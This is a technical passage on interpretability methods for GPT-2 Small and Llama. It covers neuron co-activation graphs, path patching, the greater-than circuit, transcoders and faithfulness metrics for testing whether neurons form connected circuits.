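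The number of neurons kept per layer affects every later step. If all neurons were equally likely to make their layer's top five, independently of neurons in other layers, two neurons in different layers would both do so on about 1.2 of ten million prompts in Llama and about 27 in GPT-2 Small. Requiring at least five shared prompts would therefore exclude almost no pairs in GPT-2 Small. A z-score of 8 would correspond to only 2.6 times the expected overlap in GPT-2 Small, compared with about eight times in Llama.

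The resolution γ has to be scaled to the link weights. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov point out that when γ equals the largest weight in the graph, the optimal grouping puts every node in its own group. With the z-score used here, two neurons that always appear together get a weight of √(N − 1), where N is the number of prompts. This is 3,162 for ten million prompts but 1,000 for one million, so with one million prompts a γ of 1,024 would leave every neuron in its own group. Someone using one million prompts would have to divide the six γ values by about 3.2 before allowing for the change of model.

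Balogh found his set of usually active neurons only in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which is a reason to leave that layer out of the graph or treat it separately. The remaining layers should go into one graph, unlike in Helm-Burger's clustering. Each of Wang's five communities of attention heads spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, and groups of neurons may be just as spread out. A graph of eleven layers can't meet the requirement of twelve, so coverage should be reported as a share of the layers.

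Evidence on how well gradient scores work in GPT-2 is mixed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) studied a closely related score, the gradient multiplied by the difference between two activations. Its theory predicts small errors for GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. On the same task, *RelP* (2025) found that a modified method matched the true effects of patching better than the plain gradient did in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large. The improvement in GPT-2 Small was noticeable for the first MLP layer. A sensible check is to zero the top-scoring neurons one at a time on a few hundred prompts and compare the measured effects with the scores.

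The mean is a better replacement than zero because the sufficiency test removes about 3,000 neurons per layer at once. An inactive GPT-2 neuron often has a slightly negative activation, and thousands of these values add up to a constant contribution that later layers depend on. Zeroing them all could push the KL divergence above 0.2 even if the group accounts for everything that varies with the prompt. All three tests must then use the same replacement. A version that ablates every position, not just the last, could follow *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) in leaving the first token unchanged, because attention heads attend to that position by default.

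GPT-2 may also have fewer small groups to find. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) removed as much of GPT-2 XL as it could while preserving the model's ability to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Of the first 19 MLP layers, it removed nine entirely and kept between 2,326 and 5,851 of the 6,400 neurons in each of the other ten. The search may not have found the smallest possible set, and the task depends heavily on attention heads, but these counts are still far above one neuron per layer. If a run on GPT-2 Small explained hardly any prompts, it would be worth raising the limit of 128 neurons before concluding that the search had failed.

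## Showing that the neurons in a group act on one another

A group of neurons in GPT-2 Small could pass all three of Shilov and colleagues' tests without being a circuit, because its members might each raise the correct token's logit without affecting one another. Ruling this out requires evidence that some members change the activations of others and that the prediction depends on those changes. Published work on GPT-2 traces links from attention heads to neurons and from one MLP layer to another, but rarely from one neuron to another.

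### Two neurons with and without a connection

In an invented example, one neuron in layer 5 and one in layer 9 each raise the logit of "1970" by 1 per unit of activation. After "The year after 1969 is", the layer 5 neuron has an activation of 2 and the layer 9 neuron has an activation of 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that GELU leaves positive inputs unchanged and that normalisation does nothing.

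The later neuron reads a residual stream that already contains the earlier neuron's contribution, so

later neuron's input = input from everything else + (w_out of earlier · w_in of later) × activation of earlier

The dot product in brackets is the weight product of the two neurons. In model A the weight product is 0, so the whole input of 3 comes from everything else. In model B the weight product is 1 and everything else supplies 1, so the input is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.

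| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight product | 0 | 1 |
| Later neuron's activation, intact model | 3 | 3 |
| Later neuron's activation without the earlier neuron | 3 | 1 |
| Change in the logit without both neurons | −5 | −5 |
| Change in the logit without the earlier neuron | −2 | −4 |
| Change in the logit without the later neuron | −3 | −3 |

Removing both neurons lowers the logit by 5 in either model, so testing the whole group doesn't distinguish the models. Removing only the earlier neuron does, because in model B this also lowers the later neuron's activation. In model B, the drops in the logit from removing each neuron alone add up to 7 rather than 5, because either removal breaks the route that runs through both neurons.

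### Weight products, recorded activations and path patching

The weight product is the easiest to check, because it can be computed without running the model on text. Wang's map of GPT-2's attention heads relies on a similar product. But GPT-2 Small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers, and some pairs' weight vectors will align by chance. If all the weight vectors pointed in random directions, a typical cosine similarity would be about 0.04 and the largest would be about 0.21. A high product also doesn't show that the model uses the connection. If the later neuron's input from everything else were −10, and the earlier neuron added 2, the later neuron would stay inactive. When the product is zero, the earlier neuron may still affect the later one indirectly, through a third neuron or an attention head.

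Ablating the earlier neuron and recording the later one's activation measures both direct and indirect effects. The result should be compared with the effect of ablating other neurons in the earlier neuron's layer that are about as active. If the later neuron's activation drops just as much when those are ablated, it is probably responding to the general disturbance caused by ablation.

Path patching isolates a single connection. For two neurons, it works like this:

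1. Run the model on the original prompt and store all the activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt, such as "The year after 1949 is", and store the earlier neuron's activation.
3. In the later neuron's input on the original prompt, swap the earlier neuron's contribution for the one from the second prompt. Leave every other contribution as it was, and calculate the later neuron's new activation.
4. Run the original prompt again with this new activation in place, and measure the answer.

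Suppose the earlier neuron in model B has an activation of 0.5 on the second prompt. The later neuron's input becomes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the logit of "1970" falls by 1.5. The earlier neuron's own contribution to the logit does not change, so the fall measures only the effect that passes through the connection.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching and used it to study attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Its version holds the other heads fixed but recomputes the MLPs, so an effect that travels through an MLP still counts as direct. Testing a connection between two neurons also requires holding the neurons in the layers between them fixed.

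One can test a whole group the same way by replacing each member's contribution with its mean in the inputs to the other members, while leaving it unchanged in the logits and in the inputs to all other components. If the model still makes the same prediction, the members don't need to act directly on one another to produce it. The "an" neurons in Llama contribute redundantly to the prediction, as one would expect if they acted in parallel, but they could still be connected to one another.

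### Attention heads that activate next-token neurons

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied what activates neurons like the " an" neuron, which Neo had found earlier with Miller. They examined GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and two Pythia models. They call a neuron a "next-token neuron" if its output weights closely match a token's vector. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the highest congruence from each of the last five layers and, for each neuron, picked the 20 texts out of 10,000 that activated it most.

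To find which heads were responsible, they calculated

score = output of the head · input weights of the neuron

A head's score is a weight product that uses the head's actual output in place of a neuron's output weights. A head counted as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads.

Some heads were active on only some of a neuron's texts. One head activated the neuron for "as" after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such". For the "number" neuron, one head was active for positions in a ranking ("peaked at number one") and another for identification numbers ("passport number"). If this reading is right, the neuron promotes the token, while different heads detect different contexts in which the token is likely to come next.

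The researchers had GPT-4 describe what distinguished the texts on which a head was active, then use the description to predict whether the head would be active on ten new texts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A few heads scored well, but the typical description was not very useful for prediction.

Neo and colleagues also ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on texts where the head had been active, with p-values of about 10⁻⁵ in GPT-2 Small, 4 × 10⁻¹³ in Medium and 2 × 10⁻²³ in Large. However, the changes were small compared with the original probabilities. They suggest that similar heads, or backup heads of the kind involved in self-repair, may have made up for the loss.

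Another problem is that the ablation measured the token's probability, not the neuron's activation. A head that responds to "as early" might raise the logit of "as" directly or through other neurons. Repeating the ablation with the next-token neuron held at its original activation would show how much of the effect passes through it.

### Neurons that respond to a whole passage

In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, one can predict much of what activates a neuron from the weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used six heads that spread their attention widely and whose attention depends only weakly on which tokens are present. A head's attention to a token is that token's score divided by the sum of the scores of all the tokens so far. For these heads, the sum is fairly stable from one text to another. Gibson therefore measured it on a single "calibration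 text" and treated it as a constant. Each token then adds a predictable amount to a neuron's input:

input from the six heads ≈ Σ (weight of the position × contribution of the token)

Without running the model on more text, one can now list the tokens that push a neuron up or down. For neuron 704, the tokens that push hardest in one direction include "favour", "centre" and "London", while "favor", "color" and "Texas" push in the other. The neuron appears to separate Commonwealth from American English. Gibson reports hundreds of neurons that respond to such properties of the surrounding text, including properties that the calibration text lacked.

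The approximation shifts about 5% of each head's attention to the wrong positions, which should matter little for neurons that sum over many tokens. Programming texts are a bigger problem, because they contain unusual proportions of very common words and two of the heads are sensitive to those.

The method covers only the neuron's input. It would be natural to look for a connection between neuron 704 and a later neuron that promotes British spellings, and the product of their weights would be easy to calculate.

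### The greater-than circuit

The most complete trace of MLP computation in GPT-2 Small concerns sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model has to continue with two digits, and a sensible answer is greater than 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured

probability difference = P(years after the start year) − P(all other years)

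Over 10,000 such sentences, the average was 81.7%.

For path patching, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 should then promote almost any year, including wrong ones. They began with the components that affect the logits directly and worked backwards. The last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) mattered most. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs use it.

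By patching different routes separately, the researchers could see whether an MLP layer worked directly or through later ones:

| MLP layer | Drop in performance, direct route to the logits | Drop in performance, routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 8 therefore affects the output mostly by changing what later layers compute, which is serial computation. Layer 10 acts mostly on the logits directly. Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can act only on the logits.

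Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct contribution of each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons in turn. Patching most of them made almost no difference. None of the important ones could compare years alone, because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A neuron that promotes years after 60 promotes them for every start year on which it is active. But neurons active for different start years can add up to the right answer. The ten most important neurons together gave a rough version of the comparison, and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

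So the neurons within layer 10 contribute in parallel, while the layers work partly in series. This experiment traced single neurons only along their direct route to the logits, so we don't yet know which neurons in layer 8 affect which neurons in layer 10. Patching the connections between the top neurons in the two layers would be a manageable next experiment.

The circuit did well when the researchers tested it as a whole. When they fed the altered year to everything outside the circuit, the probability difference was still 72.7%. When they fed it to the circuit instead, the difference fell to −36.6%. Other circuits of similar size and position did very badly if they included none of the right heads or none of the right MLPs.

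### The same task in transcoder features

Goodfire later returned to this task with a cross-layer transcoder, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network trained to imitate a model's MLPs. It turns the input of each MLP layer into a large number of features, few of which are active at once, and uses them to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph then shows how strongly the features influence one another and the logits on a particular prompt.

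For Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, 16 times the number of neurons in GPT-2 Small. They chose the most influential features on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and examined them across all start years. One feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. A fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, although the task calls for larger ones, and another favoured even years when the start year was odd.

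Goodfire describes this picture as somewhat less clean than the one from neurons, and says this may be partly because the features were chosen from a single prompt. The study reports attributions but no ablations, so it doesn't show that GPT-2's answer depends on any of these features.

Cross-layer transcoders can also hide interactions between neurons. Suppose a neuron in layer 8 activates a neuron in layer 10, which raises a logit. Since a layer-8 feature can write directly to layer 10's output, the transcoder may learn a single feature that reproduces the outputs of both neurons. The graph would then show one step from that feature to the logit, although GPT-2 takes two. A missing link in such a graph is therefore weak evidence that the neurons aren't connected.

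### Neurons against learned features

Many researchers prefer learned features because they think neurons are the wrong unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, point out that superposition can undermine explanations of single neurons. Superposition would also affect the connections between neurons. If an earlier neuron responds to both years and brackets, its connection to a later neuron may matter for years but not for brackets, and an average over all text would hide that difference.

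The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a vector of activations from a longer list of features, most of them zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two kinds of unit in Llama-3.1-8B. The task was subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers", where "like" is right and "likes" is wrong. They measured m, the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, with different units held at their mean activations:

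faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

completeness = (m with everything except the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries in the MLP layers' outputs, the units that Liu and colleagues used in GPT-2 Small. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used these output entries as the baseline. When Arora and colleagues also switched to RelP, a better gradient-based method for scoring importance, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and autoencoder features closed.

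They also tested connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they estimated how much of each neuron's effect on the answer came from each earlier neuron, then cut the weaker connections. Keeping about 100,000 connections was enough for a faithfulness of over 80%. This comes much closer to showing that neurons act on one another than anything available for GPT-2. But 100,000 connections are too many to read in a diagram, and the researchers acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably full circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

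A second experiment, on the chat version of the model, used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers chose 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six clusters, including one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing any other cluster also changed the top answer, except the one for the word "state".

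These results fit a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but the researchers report how the clusters changed the model's answer, not how they changed one another. Recording the Austin neurons while suppressing the Texas neurons would test whether the Texas neurons affect the Austin neurons.

Arora and colleagues add that autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a circuit of learned features needs extra error terms that have no interpretation. A circuit of neurons doesn't need them, because neurons are part of the model itself. However, the 200-neuron result comes from four simple sentence patterns. It also may not hold for GPT-2, because its MLPs have no gates. Arora and colleagues suggest that the gated MLPs of newer models, which multiply two signals in each neuron, may allow neurons to stay sparse.

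### What a faithfulness score leaves open

A circuit's faithfulness depends on what replaces the rest of the model. In a hypothetical example, the full model gives the right verb a logit 4 higher than the wrong verb's.

| Replacement for ablated units | Only the circuit intact | Nothing intact | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2/4 = 0.8 |
| Zero | 1 | −1 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

Both figures are correct, but they differ because zero ablation also removes what the other units contribute on every prompt. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the replacement value, and two circuits' scores are comparable only if both studies used the same value.

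Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, set out a stricter way to state and test a claim. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, and every other path receives input from a different text. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in the output with only the listed paths intact) / (average change with none of them intact)

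They tried this on induction in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. In the standard account, an earlier head records at each token which token came before it, and a later head uses this information to find what to copy. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the later heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%, which still left more than half of the effect unexplained.

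The proportion explained can be misleading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the absolute change in loss on each prompt before averaging, so increases and decreases can't cancel, but they warn that any hypothesis looks good against a very bad baseline. For example, if the loss rises by 8 nats with no path intact and by 0.8 nats with the listed paths intact, the proportion explained is 90%, but a rise of 0.8 nats still cuts the correct token's probability by more than half.

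Different circuits can also fit the same behaviour. Among the six "an" neurons in Llama, for instance, several smaller sets preserve the prediction almost as well as all six do. Measuring completeness shows whether the neurons outside a small circuit can produce much of the same behaviour. If they can, the circuit is sufficient but isn't the whole mechanism. When several small circuits preserve the prediction, it is better to report all of them than to pick the neatest.

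But showing that a circuit is complete doesn't show what it computes. In the greater-than circuit, the start years lie in order along a curve in the MLPs' input, which suggests a general representation of size. Yet when Hanna and colleagues removed the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLPs might instead hold a memorised list of later years for each start year. The researchers place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and arithmetic.

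The evidence for a circuit is stronger when the circuit also explains behaviour on prompts that were not used to find it. Cutting every connection outside the greater-than circuit preserved most of GPT-2 Small's performance on two similar prompts, including one about price ranges. Hanna and colleagues also traced a mistake to this circuit. Given a sentence of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 Small favours years after 32 when it should favour earlier ones.
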